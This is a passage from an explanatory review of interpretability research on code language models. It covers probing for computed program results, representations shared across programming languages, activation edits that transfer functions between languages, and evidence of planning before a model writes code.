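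After each layer ℓ, they took the hidden state h<sub>ℓ</sub> at the last token and read it in two ways. One was a linear probe, trained separately for each layer to choose among eleven classes, the ten digits and "not a single digit". The other, context-stripped decoding, uses the model itself. Chen and colleagues gave the model only the final comment, without the code, replaced the hidden state at its last token with h<sub>ℓ</sub>, and let the remaining layers finish. If z<sub>ℓ</sub> stands for the resulting token scores and z<sub>0</sub> for the scores without the replacement, then

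q<sub>ℓ</sub> = softmax(z<sub>ℓ</sub> − z<sub>0</sub>)

Subtracting z<sub>0</sub> corrects for digits that the model would favour after such a comment anyway. The remaining layers can't attend to the code, so if q<sub>ℓ</sub> favours 5, the model got that answer from h<sub>ℓ</sub> and the comment alone.

For each program, they recorded the first layer at which the probe was right, ℓ<sub>probe</sub>, and the first at which both readings were right, ℓ<sub>both</sub>. They call the stretch between them brewing:

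Δ = ℓ<sub>both</sub> − ℓ<sub>probe</sub>

In the main model, the probe was first right 14 per cent of the way through the layers, on average, and both readings were right 50 per cent of the way through. The gap averaged 10.7 layers, or 38 per cent of the network. In the other models, the gap was between 24 and 42 per cent of the network.

### From the first layers to the answer

If the loop above followed the averages for loops in the main model, the probe would first pick 5 around layer 3. Moving the hidden state from that layer into the bare comment would lead to some other digit, while moving it from around layer 12 would lead to 5. The model only settles on its answer in layers 22 to 27, where another digit can still overtake 5.

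Chen and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. If both readings are right at the same layer at least once, they call the program resolved when the model's final answer is right and overprocessed when it is wrong. If that never happens, they average q<sub>ℓ</sub> over the last quarter of the layers. They call the program misresolved if one digit has an average probability of at least one half, and unresolved otherwise. The results for the main model were:

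| Programs (%) | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Arithmetic | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |
| Branches | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Function calls | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
| Loops | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| Unrolled loops | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |
| All | 41.5 | 26.4 | 8.5 | 23.7 |

These percentages leave out 650 programs for which the probe was wrong at every layer. The model resolved only 24.9 per cent of loops with four iterations, so it would probably have failed on the example above.

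Nested function calls were harder still. The share of resolved programs fell from 61.1 per cent with one call to 2.5 per cent with three. The proofs about fixed depth concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't explain a drop over so few calls.

Chen and colleagues examined 84 overprocessed programs for which the model gave a wrong digit, and traced much of the late change to attention in layers 22 and 23. Removing the direction that attention had added in those layers corrected 17 to 19 per cent of the cases they attributed to this attention, while removing a random direction corrected none.

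### Why a loop and its unrolled copy diverge

The unrolled version of `step` sets `a` to 3 and `b` to 4, then repeats the line `a, b = b, a + 1` four times. It does the same arithmetic as the loop, but the main model resolved fewer of the unrolled programs than of the loops.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues compared 107 pairs of programs, each a loop and its unrolled copy, whose readings were nearly identical up to layer 21. In layers 25 and 26, the MLPs raised the score of the correct digit more for the loop than for the copy. Transplanting the MLPs' output from the loop's run into the copy's run removed 82.6 per cent of the difference in how well the model could decode the answer. Transplanting the attention output, or MLP output from a randomly chosen program, had no effect. For these pairs, then, the model does equally well on both versions until late in the network, where it promotes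 the result more strongly for the loop.

This explains where the two versions diverge but not why the late MLPs respond more strongly to a loop. One possibility is that training data contains many more loops than repeated lines.

Loops also don't have a general advantage. With only two iterations, the main model resolved 46.1 per cent of the unrolled programs and 36.2 per cent of the loops. The 14-billion-parameter model from the same family resolved 33.5 per cent of the unrolled programs and 26.4 per cent of the loops overall. The mechanism may therefore be particular to one model and to programs of a certain length.

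### What the two readings can miss

A linear probe can do some of the arithmetic itself, so it can output a program's correct result even if the model never computed it. Suppose a program adds 1, 3 and 2, and the hidden state contains only these three numbers, each along its own direction. Their sum s is a linear function of the hidden state, and so is the score 2ks − k² for each digit k. This score is highest when k equals s, so the probe gets the right answer by picking the digit with the highest score. For s = 6, the scores are 35 for the digit 5, 36 for 6, and 35 for 7.

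The loop above has a similar shortcut. With four turns, `step` always returns the starting value of `a` plus 2, so a probe needs only that value and the number of turns. For at least half of the loops, the probe already gave the right answer after layer 0. The model is very unlikely to have run those loops by then. More likely, the starting value and the number of turns had reached the last token, and the probe either computed the answer from them or was right by chance, since the answers cluster between 3 and 6.

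Context-stripped decoding is more convincing because it uses the model's own layers, but these layers may also do some of the arithmetic. If h<sub>12</sub> leads the model to produce 5 in the bare comment, then h<sub>12</sub> contains enough information to produce 5, but the model may not have finished the sum by layer 12.

Both readings also have to be right at only one layer, so chance agreement inflates the number of overprocessed programs. Chen and colleagues tested counting the probe's reading only when its top choice had a minimum probability. Minimums of up to 30 per cent moved as many as 21 percentage points from overprocessed to unresolved, in results pooled over all sixteen models. On average, only about 30 per cent of programs were overprocessed before this change. The claim that models often find the right answer and then lose it therefore depends heavily on low-confidence probe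 readings.

Some of their interventions have a similar problem. They moved hidden states into another bare comment, this time about a variable called `x`. At the layer where both readings first agreed on the right digit, the model produced that digit for 20 to 44 per cent of programs, depending on the group, compared with 3 to 18 per cent a few layers earlier. But they had chosen this layer using nearly the same operation, so a jump there is unsurprising. Another intervention mixed 30 per cent of the hidden state from that layer into a later one. This corrected the model's answers for an average of 47.8 per cent of the overprocessed programs tested, but it also made 4 to 40 per cent of the right answers wrong, depending on the group.

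The readings can also miss answers that the model gets right. For 8,255 programs, the two readings were never both correct at the same layer, but the main model still answered 1,460 of them (17.7 per cent) correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing a digit. Among programs that only pass a value along, 91.5 per cent of these correct answers appeared as a digit in the code. The model may have copied the digit from the code in its last layers, which context-stripped decoding can't detect because it removes the code.

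### When the answer is already in the prompt

If a prompt asks for the result of `largest([3, 7, 5])`, the answer is one of the numbers in the list. A probe that picks one of the three at random is right a third of the time, even though it has no information about which is largest. Guessing among ten digits is right only 10 per cent of the time, so a fairer baseline is 1/K, where K is the number of different candidate values in the prompt.

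In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) used this baseline on real Python. They ran reference solutions from MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of programming exercises, with a tracer that recorded a variable's final value. Four code models predicted this value correctly 70 to 75 per cent of the time. The researchers asked whether a probe could still find the right value when the model got it wrong.

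Three of the four probes scored 2.8 to 3.7 times a baseline of 10 per cent. But the probes scored only 0.9 to 1.2 times the 1/K baseline, which was about 31 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence interval included 1/K for all four models. A probe that only recognised which values were in the prompt could have done about as well.

This doesn't show that the models failed to run the code. Their own accuracy was more than twice 31 per cent, so they can't have been picking values from the prompt at random. They may have worked out the results or relied on familiar patterns in well-known exercises. Overprocessing implies that the correct result is present inside the model when its answer is wrong, and evidence of this from real code is missing.

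Ravulapalli and Chadha did find such evidence in a more controlled setting. Six models had to track a variable through Python programs whose text didn't contain its final value. When the models answered wrongly, probes recovered the right value at 5.8 to 9.3 times the 1/K baseline rate. But in 29 to 41 per cent of cases, the right value was the model's second choice, and no probe did better than the model's token scores.

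Their other tests were less favourable. On Boxes, a task about tracking changing contents, probes recovered the original contents stated in the prompt 54 to 87 per cent of the time, but the current contents at most 29 per cent of the time. On CRUXEval, a benchmark in which models predict the output of short functions, each model made only 7 to 12 errors. The plan had called for at least 40, so this test provides little evidence.

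### Giving the model a wrong hint

Researchers can also add a probe's reading to the prompt as a hint and see whether the model's answers improve. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari did this in *Legible Failures* (2026), using a task that involves no computation. Each prompt randomly pairs eight nouns with eight action words, continues with 64 random tokens, and asks which action was paired with one of the nouns. When a model answered wrongly, a probe still found the right action about 32 per cent of the time, averaged over 14 models, compared with a one-in-eight baseline of 12.5 per cent. When the researchers asked about a different noun but kept the list the same, the probe's choice usually changed to match, so it wasn't just detecting which words were present.

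Adding the probe's reading just before the question raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 percentage points in six models. To check whether any reminder would help, the researchers also tried a hint in the same format with a wrong action in it. The wrong hint lowered accuracy in all 18 runs, by 9.6 points on average, so the benefit came from the hint's content.

The same control failed on executed Python, where Ravulapalli and Chadha found that wrong hints repaired errors in every model. In the clearest case, a DeepSeek model scored 0.49 with the probe's reading and 0.33 with a wrong one. The probe's reading may have helped there, but much of the improvement didn't depend on having the right value. Perhaps any hint helped by showing the model the form of the answer.

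Stored pairs and computed values may also differ when a later step replaces an earlier value, as happens every time an assignment such as `best = n` runs. In one version of the noun task, a later instruction replaced the original action. On the models' errors, the probe then did hardly better than the 1/K baseline, and stating the replacement rule in the prompt didn't help.

### Recoverable results and used ones

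Even a probe that is right whenever the model is wrong doesn't prove that the model has lost the answer by the time it produces its scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple counterexample. Suppose the right answer Z is either 0 or 1, the final hidden state contains Z, and the model computes these two scores:

S = (0, Z − 2)

The scores are (0, −2) if the correct answer is 0 and (0, −1) if it is 1. The model chooses the answer with the highest score, so it always outputs 0, even though the correct answer can always be determined from the second score. In a test on 193 errors of a fully trained 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, again with pairs of words, a decoder using the final hidden state showed no advantage over one using only the candidate scores.

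Interventions provide better evidence that such information can affect the output. Early in the same model's training, steering towards the probe's choice repaired 3 of 324 errors. At the end of training, it repaired 174 of 271, while steering in a random direction with the same strength repaired 21. But the pairs in this test were stated in the prompt, and a direction that repairs errors isn't necessarily one that the model uses on its own.

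The strongest evidence that models work out a program's result internally comes from short programs. Models with at most 14 billion parameters often give a correct digit without writing any steps, and one of their hidden states is often enough to produce that digit without the code. Chen and colleagues found that their ranking of models carries over to CRUXEval, which suggests that the ability isn't limited to programs from their generator. That comparison doesn't show that models process longer programs in the same stages.

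It is also unclear whether the models follow a program's trace or take shortcuts such as adding 2 to the starting value of `a`. Both readings are of the final result, not the values in between. In the loop above, `a` is 4 after two turns. If a model runs the loop, it should store this 4 somewhere, and changing it to 7 should change the answer from 5 to 8.

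## How models separate what a program does from the language it is written in

These experiments used only Python programs. A Java or Haskell programmer would write `largest` differently, but the function would return the same number for the same list. A model trained on many programming languages could learn how to find a maximum separately in each language, or learn it once and represent the details of each language separately. Learning it once would help explain how a model turns a description into a program, because "return the largest number in a list" describes a task without describing any language's syntax.

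### English words in the middle layers

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that language models convert different kinds of input, such as Chinese, code and images, into one shared form in their middle layers. The last layers then convert the result into the format of the output. If a model learned mostly from English, the logit lens should show English words in the middle layers even when the input is code.

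One test of this used Llama-2, an older open model, and Python programs from MBPP. After the second comma in `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]`, a number comes next, but an English speaker listing the same items might say "and". At 6,923 such commas, "and" scored higher than the actual next token in the middle layers, and lower in the last layers. The words "or" and "not" scored lower than "and", so the effect wasn't just a higher score for any short English word. But English lists also have commas, often followed by "and", so the model may treat the two kinds of comma alike without representing what a Python list is.

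A result about function arguments is harder to explain this way. Python's `range(2, 10)` counts from 2 up to 9, and its two parameters are a start and an end, though neither word appears in the call. For 540 arguments of various functions, the hidden state just before the argument was closer to the parameter's name in the early and middle layers, and closer to the argument itself only in the last ones. Wu and colleagues then subtracted the model's output vector for "end" from its vector for "start", and added the result to the hidden state at the opening bracket in 159 calls of the form `range(n)`. At the most effective strength of this edit, the model wrote `range(0, n)` instead in 67 per cent of cases. The model therefore causally uses something that corresponds to these English words when it writes code. However, the edit changed only the program's form, because `range(n)` and `range(0,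 n)` do the same thing.

The natural way to study how models turn descriptions into programs is to compare a whole function with its English specification. Wu and colleagues found that the match between the two was often too abstract and inexact to produce similar hidden states.

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the logit-lens test to seven programming languages in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*. They had two models, CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, translate 581 pieces of code between every pair of languages, and recorded the ten likeliest tokens at each layer. English words and programming keywords both had low probability in the first half of the layers. Their probabilities rose sharply around layer 15 of 32, and for some layers exceeded that of the correct token. When CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, which writes a range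 as two dots, the intermediate layers produced words such as "interval", "range" and "until", which are not keywords in either language.

Most of the words were English. Among programming languages, the output language came first, followed by C++ and C#. This ranking is weak evidence that models favour C++ and C#, because their keyword lists are some of the longest, which gives them more chances to match. Many keywords, such as `if` and `while`, are also English words.

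*Beyond Language* (2026) found a limit to this sharing. In five models, copying hidden states from an English version of a problem into a run on the same problem in mathematical notation left 65 to 73 per cent of the ten most likely next tokens unchanged. Copying them into a run on a code version left only 16 to 22 per cent unchanged. The paper attributes the difference to code stating a problem as a procedure. But the copying replaced the entire hidden state, including anything the model needs to track its place in the code's syntax, so English and code could still share part of their representation despite the low overlap.

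### Shared neurons and language-specific ones

Kargaran and colleagues looked for language-specific neurons, meaning those often active on text in one or two languages and seldom on the rest. For each of eleven programming languages and English, they switched off about 400 of these neurons and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off a language's neurons mostly hurt prediction of that language. The exceptions were C# and Java, whose hidden states closely resemble those of several other languages and whose supposedly specific neurons seemed to be shared. In CodeLlama, the method clearly separated only English.

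A neuron can be active without having much influence on the output. Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, therefore multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss, which measures how much a small change in the activation would alter the model's predictions. They counted a neuron as specific to a language if its score there was at least 1.5 times its score in any other. They then set these neurons to zero and had the model solve programming exercises in five languages. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table gives the percentage of exercises that the model solved in at least one of three attempts:

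| Neurons removed | Python | JavaScript | Java | C++ | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 40.9 | 49.4 | 47.6 | 34.8 |
| 4,656 specific to Python | 7.9 | 9.2 | 36.6 | 29.3 | 26.8 |
| 4,656 at random | 37.8 | 37.2 | 40.2 | 36.6 | 31.1 |
| 315 specific to Go | 44.5 | 43.9 | 49.4 | 38.4 | 4.3 |
| 315 at random | 48.2 | 42.7 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 32.9 |
| 12,087 shared | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12,087 at random | 21.3 | 12.4 | 16.5 | 14.6 | 8.0 |

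The Go neurons are highly specific to Go, but removing the Python neurons also severely impaired the model's JavaScript. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removing the Python neurons had almost no effect on JavaScript, so how much languages share neurons varies between models.

The shared neurons are less than 1 per cent of the total, and without them the model solved no problems. This shows that they are important, but not that they represent what programs do. A model that could no longer write any coherent text would also score zero, and removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons cut the model's score by more than half in every language.

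Yin and colleagues also compared hidden states layer by layer, first between a program and a copy with all its variable names replaced by random strings, then between programs that solve the same exercise in different languages. In both comparisons, hidden states were most alike in the middle layers, 8 to 15 in the Llama model and 31 to 43 in the Qwen model. A linear probe for each token's place in the syntax tree did worst in the same regions. They conclude that the middle layers represent a program's logic with little of its syntax.

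That conclusion is plausible, but the similarity scores are a loose measure because they don't subtract a baseline for unrelated programs. Any two programs might look more alike in the middle layers. AST-Probe also found syntax easiest to recover in the middle layers, although it examined smaller models and tried to rebuild the shape of the whole syntax tree.

### The same sum in symbols, words and Python

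Llama-3-8B correctly solves 97 per cent of a set of multiplication problems when they are written in Python, but only 75 per cent in ordinary symbols and 65 per cent as word problems. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, investigated whether the model uses different neurons for the three formats or the same neurons less successfully.

For each format, they ranked neurons from layer 16 onwards by how much each one affected the answer. The rankings agreed most when limited to the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. Replacing the shared neurons' activations with their averages quickly destroyed the model's ability to do arithmetic, while doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

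They then looked for problems that the model solved in Python but got wrong in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the top 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97 per cent of errors in addition and subtraction. It corrected 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. Copying from word problems worked about as well. In division, copying from word problems corrected about 90 per cent of errors, but the share corrected by copying from Python varied more.

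Copying neurons from the successful run shows that all three formats express results through many of the same neurons. Naganna and colleagues also infer that the formats share a mechanism for arithmetic, but the copying may have delivered a finished answer instead of repairing the calculation. The successful run used the same two numbers, so it already contained the right answer. A probe could read that answer from the hidden state from layer 19 onwards, and the copied neurons include some in those layers.

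The shared neurons' roles also match only partly across formats. Naganna and colleagues classified each neuron by the numerical pattern it responds to, such as results in a certain range. For addition, 54 per cent of the shared neurons had exactly the same classification in all three formats. The average over the four operations was 31 per cent, though many of the remaining neurons matched partially.

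### Writing a program without rereading the description

*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how models turn descriptions into programs. The researchers first tested whether a model can write a program after losing access to the description.

In Christensen and colleagues' experiment, each prompt described a task and then gave formatting instructions that were the same for every task. As a transformer reads a prompt, each layer computes two vectors at every position, a key and a value. Attention uses the key to set how much weight the position gets, and the value is the content that the position passes on. The software stores both for later tokens to use. The researchers let the model read the whole prompt, then blocked attention to the description and had the model write the program.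 The model could then get information about the task only from the keys and values at the formatting instructions, which it had computed while the description was visible.

They ran this test on 26 models with 31 tasks, each in ten programming languages, which makes 310 problems. A program had to pass six tests. The tasks range from adding up a number's digits to invented functions that no model could have memorised. One of these, "dromber", starts with a total s of 0 and goes through a number's digits from left to right. An even digit d changes the total to 2s + d, and an odd digit changes it to s + d². For 34, the total becomes 9 and then 22. (The function returns only the last five digits of the total.)

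The best coding models still solved a substantial share of the problems, while weaker ones mostly depended on the description. Christensen and colleagues say the successful models compile the description, like a compiler that translates a program once and then no longer needs the source code. The information these models retain is the compiled program state.

Something other than coding ability may produce this state. The models that did best are also newer, and many have layers that attend only to nearby tokens or use a recurrent memory. Such layers can't always look back at the description, so these models need to carry information forward. Training after the initial stage also seems to matter. Without instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the models' performance fell much more when they couldn't reread the description, though these versions also needed a different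 prompt.

The compiled state has limited capacity. In one experiment, Gemma-4-31B had to write Python code to sum a number's digits while following up to ten extra instructions about strategy, variable names, comments and the like. The more instructions there were, the longer the closing text had to be for the state to hold them. Instructions that affected the computation less were more likely to be lost. The model followed all the instructions when it could reread the description.

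### An edit made from other languages

Christensen and colleagues hypothesise that the compiled state is a sum of separate contributions:

Z(f, λ, s) ≈ Z₀ + Z<sub>F</sub>(f) + Z<sub>L</sub>(λ) + Z<sub>S</sub>(s)

Z stands for all the keys and values at the closing instructions, and Z₀ is the part common to all tasks. The function f is what the program computes, and λ is the programming language. The strategy s is either iteration, such as a loop, or recursion, in which a function calls itself. If the formula is right, switching from one function to another should change Z in the same way in every language. A researcher could then measure the change in some languages and apply it in another.

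Suppose a prompt requests a Java function that adds up the digits of a whole number, and the aim is to make the model multiply them instead. The edit is

Δ = average over λ′ of [Z̄(product, λ′) − Z̄(sum, λ′)]

where Z̄ is the average state for prompts with that function and language, and λ′ runs over the languages other than Java. To see what the averaging does, imagine that a state is just two numbers, the first depending mainly on the function and the second mainly on the language. All the numbers here are invented:

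| | Sum | Product | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | (2, 9) | (6, 10) | (4, 1) |
| Ruby | (2, 7) | (6, 6) | (4, −1) |
| Average | | | (4, 0) |

Subtracting removes most of what depends on the language, and averaging removes the small differences that remain. The edit is computed without any Java programs, but if the Java state for the sum is (2, 3), adding the edit gives (6, 3), which should be the Java state for the product.

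For the original request, the model might have written this:

```
int total = 0;
while (n > 0) {
    total += n % 10;
    n /= 10;
}
return total;
```

For 375, this returns 15, but the product is 105. Changing `+=` to `*=` isn't enough, because a total that starts at 0 stays at 0. The total has to start at 1, but then the program needs a special case for the number 0, whose only digit is 0. The edit specifies none of these changes, so the model has to write a suitable program from the altered state.

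### Transport, installation and composition

Christensen and colleagues used such edits in three increasingly difficult tests:

| Test | What the prompt specifies | What the edit supplies | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | digit sum, Java | change from sum to product | digit product in Java |
| Installation | Java | product | digit product in Java |
| Composition | neither | product and Java, from separate edits | digit product in Java |

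During transport and installation, the researchers blocked attention to the description so that its wording couldn't contradict the edit. For composition, they took the function edit from prompts for other programming languages and the language edit from prompts for other functions, so none of the prompts used to make either edit asked for a digit product in Java.

They chose the three models that had done best without the description: Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B. They added RWKV-7 13B, a recurrent network that can keep the task only in its memory, and, as a control, Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code. Most conditions had 36 trials, covering four functions in nine languages. They never used Python as the target language because all the models write it by default, which would have inflated the scores.

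In all four main models, function and language edits made from other languages generally worked nearly as well as edits made from the target language. Composing a function with a language also often succeeded. Strategy edits could switch a program between iteration and recursion, but supplying function, language and strategy together was much harder. None of this worked in Pythia, so the method does not work in every language model.

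A further experiment made the edits more general. It used modifications such as doubling a function's result, and applied them to functions such as the largest digit. To make a model return twice the largest digit in Ruby, for example, Christensen and colleagues took the difference between doubled and ordinary versions of other functions, in other languages and with other wordings. For 375, the right result is 14. No prompt behind the edit had described this function, so the model couldn't simply have received a stored copy of it. The results out of 160 attempts were:

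| Model | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| RWKV-7 13B | 111 (69%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88 (55%) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 71 (44%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48 (30%) |

Random edits and edits for the wrong modification never produced the target function. In 48 of RWKV's 49 failures, the program showed signs of the intended modification but implemented it incorrectly. These success rates are well below what a general formula for adding functions together would predict, but they are still impressive because the edit's sources did not contain the target's combination of parts.

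### From one example to another language

A program can also serve as a specification. Christensen and colleagues showed a model one program and told it to write the same function. They saved the model's internal state at the closing instructions and moved it into a prompt that contained no example. They named the output language only after that. They used four functions on the digits of a number, two of them deliberately unusual. One of the unusual ones, "kanex", adds 1 to each digit before summing, so 375 gives 4 + 8 + 6 = 18.

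They counted only cases in which the model could already write the function without rereading the example (for RWKV, cases in which it succeeded with ordinary access). The table also shows how often the model reproduced the example exactly when the input and output languages were the same:

| | Qualifying cases, of 360 | Correct after the move | Exact copies, example visible | Exact copies after the move |
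|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 282 | 263 | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 260 | 248 | 35 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 177 | 173 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| RWKV-7 13B | 307 | 307 | 35 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

When the state held the function, it almost always worked in the new language, but Qwen's state held the function less than half the time. Without the state, the models never wrote the right function.

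In the two Gemma models and Qwen, the state apparently isn't a copy of the example, since the programs these models wrote from the state were often correct but almost never identical to the example. RWKV's memory, however, held enough of the text to reproduce most examples word for word, so its perfect score might come from translating a stored program rather than from an abstract representation of the function.

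Averaging the states from several languages worked well for ordinary functions but could lose unusual details. In Gemma-4-31B, the average state for kanex made the model write a plain digit sum in all ten languages, without the extra 1 that the state from a single example preserved in 42 of 50 cases. Averaging over languages therefore keeps the familiar part of a computation most reliably, which might make functions look more alike inside a model than they are.

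Christensen and colleagues also trained models on nine Python examples of one invented function. The capable models could then write the function in several other languages, but Pythia could write it only in Python. The result fits a representation shared across languages, though it would also occur if the models stored the Python version and translated it when needed.

### Why training might produce separate parts

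The Factored World Hypothesis, from earlier work by several of the same researchers, may explain this separation. Under this hypothesis, if independent processes generate the data, a network trained to predict the data can represent each process in its own part of the hidden state. What a program does and the language it is written in are approximately independent, because most functions can be written in most languages.

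A model can save space by sharing one representation of functions across programming languages. Suppose it handles 20 languages and needs 10 dimensions for the functions, plus 5 for the details of each language. Separate copies of the functions for every language would take 20 × (10 + 5) = 300 dimensions, while a single shared copy would take 10 + 20 × 5 = 110. This saving explains why a network would benefit from sharing, but it doesn't prove that training will lead to a shared copy, because both arrangements can support equally good predictions.

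To test this, Christensen and colleagues built an artificial dataset with three "functions" and eight "languages". A function is a rule for generating a sequence of the symbols 0, 1 and 2. One function generates two random symbols and then, usually, their sum modulo 3, such as 2, 2, 1. Another rarely repeats a symbol. The language determines which tokens represent the symbols in the text. About 80 per cent of the time, it uses tokens that all the languages share. Otherwise it uses its own, so language A might write 2 as `c` and language B might write it as `γ`. The text also contains runs of blank tokens, which hold no information about the task and stand in for the closing instructions.

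The researchers trained two kinds of small transformer on this text. In one, each layer could attend only to the current token and the seven before it. The other used dense attention, so every token could attend to all earlier ones. Both came within 0.001 nats of the best possible prediction loss. The researchers then applied the composition test. The model read 36 tokens that left both the function and the language uncertain, followed by four blanks. They blocked attention to the 36 tokens and added a function edit and a language edit at the blanks.

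The success rate for composition was 0.99 with the short attention window and 0.09 with dense attention. The dense model stored almost nothing at the blanks that could be edited. Even when it had read a prompt for the right function and language, blocking attention to that prompt reduced its score to 0.08. Its predictions then implied a probability of about one third for the right function, the same as guessing among three.

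A model with dense attention can attend to the original text from any later position, so it does not need to store the task at the blanks, while a model with a short window must pass the information along before the text falls outside the window. Similarly, many of the large models that keep a compiled state also restrict attention in some layers. However, the small model with the short window had eight layers and the one with dense attention had four, so the window may not explain the whole difference.

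The experiment shows that learning to predict text is enough to produce separate, reusable parts under some conditions, but that a model can predict equally well without having them at a given place. The dense model may represent functions and languages separately somewhere else. As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't establish that large models acquired their compiled states for the same reason, and the hypothesis largely doesn't explain the internal form of those states.

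### Where the separation breaks down

The main tests used only four functions: the sum of a number's digits, their product, the sum of their squares, and the count of even digits. All four go through the digits one at a time and combine them, so the programs have nearly the same structure. The main tests include no change as large as turning a digit sum into a graph search. The researchers also chose functions that the models could already write without rereading the description.

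The results depend just as much on the choice of models. Three of the four were the best of 26 at keeping a compiled state. In another model, Mistral-Small-3.2, the same edits mostly failed. When the description stayed visible, the model followed it instead of the edit. Blocking the description made the edits work more often, but also made the model much worse at programming. Mistral may keep similar information where these edits don't reach, such as at the description itself.

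In the main tests, the prompts that supplied an edit described each function in exactly the same words as the prompt that received it, so the edit could have carried traces of the wording. When Christensen and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, most edits still worked, but less often. Averaging over several phrasings seemed to help. The compiled state therefore captures more than the particular words of a description, but still depends partly on them.

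The additive formula holds only over short distances. In Gemma-4-31B, an edit that added squaring to the digit sum could also produce a squared product, but only when the edit's strength was within a limited range. When the researchers gradually moved the state from one function to another, the model kept writing the first function, produced more invalid programs near the midpoint, and then switched abruptly to the second.

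A program's strategy separates least cleanly from its language. Christensen and colleagues took an edit for iteration from Haskell, which has no ordinary loops, and applied it to a Java prompt in Gemma-4-31B. Java programmers would normally write a `while` loop for this task, and the model did too when the prompt asked in words for iteration. With the edit, it wrote valid Java that processed the digits as a stream and combined them, which the researchers call "Haskell flavored". In another case, the edit led the model to write a Java function that called itself with a running total.

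They suggest correcting the formula by changing the contribution of strategy to Z<sub>S</sub>(s) + δZ<sub>S</sub>(s, λ), where the second term depends on both strategy and language. Averaging over many languages hides this term, while an edit from a single language includes it. The compiled state therefore seems to include some of the program's intended form, as well as the task, before the model writes any code.

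## What a model has settled before it writes code

Before a model writes the first token of `largest`, its hidden states might already indicate a particular later token, such as the `max` in `return max(numbers)`. They might hold part of the program's structure, such as a loop that keeps the best number so far. Or they might only indicate that the model will probably get the task right, which requires no information about the program. Researchers call all three "planning", but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

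### Encoding a token in advance

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) trains probes on a prompt's hidden states to predict properties of the response, such as its length, and treats the probes' success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen tested that inference in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). They gave models the first sentence of a simple story and asked for another sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the hidden states at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested this way, the story switched to the other animal less than 10 per cent of the time.

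The models could still attend to the rest of the prompt, so they may have taken the animal from there. But the probe's success clearly didn't show what that position controlled. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also found that strong probe results at a position don't generally mean a model uses the position to plan.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set two criteria for planning, one of them causal. Suppose a model is about to write one token and will write a target token later on. An SAE feature counts as a plan for the target if it meets both:

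- **Future-token encoding.** The logit lens, applied to the feature's direction, ranks the target among the top few tokens.
- **Precursor influence.** Subtracting a multiple of this direction from an earlier hidden state changes the next token and at least one token between it and the target, and the target disappears from the output.

If a feature encodes the target but only has an effect just before the model writes it, the model is improvising.

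Nainani and colleagues applied these criteria to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. It has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a text of 100 tokens gives over 40 million combinations of feature and position. They first narrowed these to a set of 20,000 to 30,000 that could recover at least 60 per cent of the model's next-token prediction with all the others set to zero. They kept those that encoded a future token, grouped them by layer, position and target, and steered each group together. For groups that passed, they searched backwards for the earliest position where steering had an effect. They gave no verdict if the target already appeared in the prompt or if steering produced nonsense.

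### Planned and improvised code

One MBPP exercise asks for a function that sorts pairs such as `('English', 88)` by their second item. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where `1` selects the second item because Python counts from 0. Before the model wrote the comma after `marks`, a feature at the `sorted` token already encoded the `1`, which came eight tokens after the comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model wrote a closing parenthesis instead of the comma, and the function failed its test.

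The comma therefore depended on a feature that encoded a later token, but that feature may be quite simple. It is in the first layer, where a hidden state still mostly reflects its own token, so it could represent how often programmers follow `sorted` with `x[1]`.

Another exercise asks for the nth tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Just before the model wrote the formula's first bracket, some of its features encoded the `2`. Suppressing them made it write a recursive function that gave wrong answers. Nainani and colleagues traced this plan back to the word "find", near the start of the prompt. But that word comes before the prompt names the tetrahedral number, so the hidden state there would be the same if the task were to find a prime number. The state at "find" therefore can't contain a plan for this formula, even though it can meet both criteria. Features at later positions might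 contain one.

Of 60 exercises that the model solved, it planned on 13 and improvised on 11, while the other 36 got neither label under this procedure. On an exercise like "return the largest number in a list", the model would be improvising if no feature for `max` had any effect until the token after `return`.

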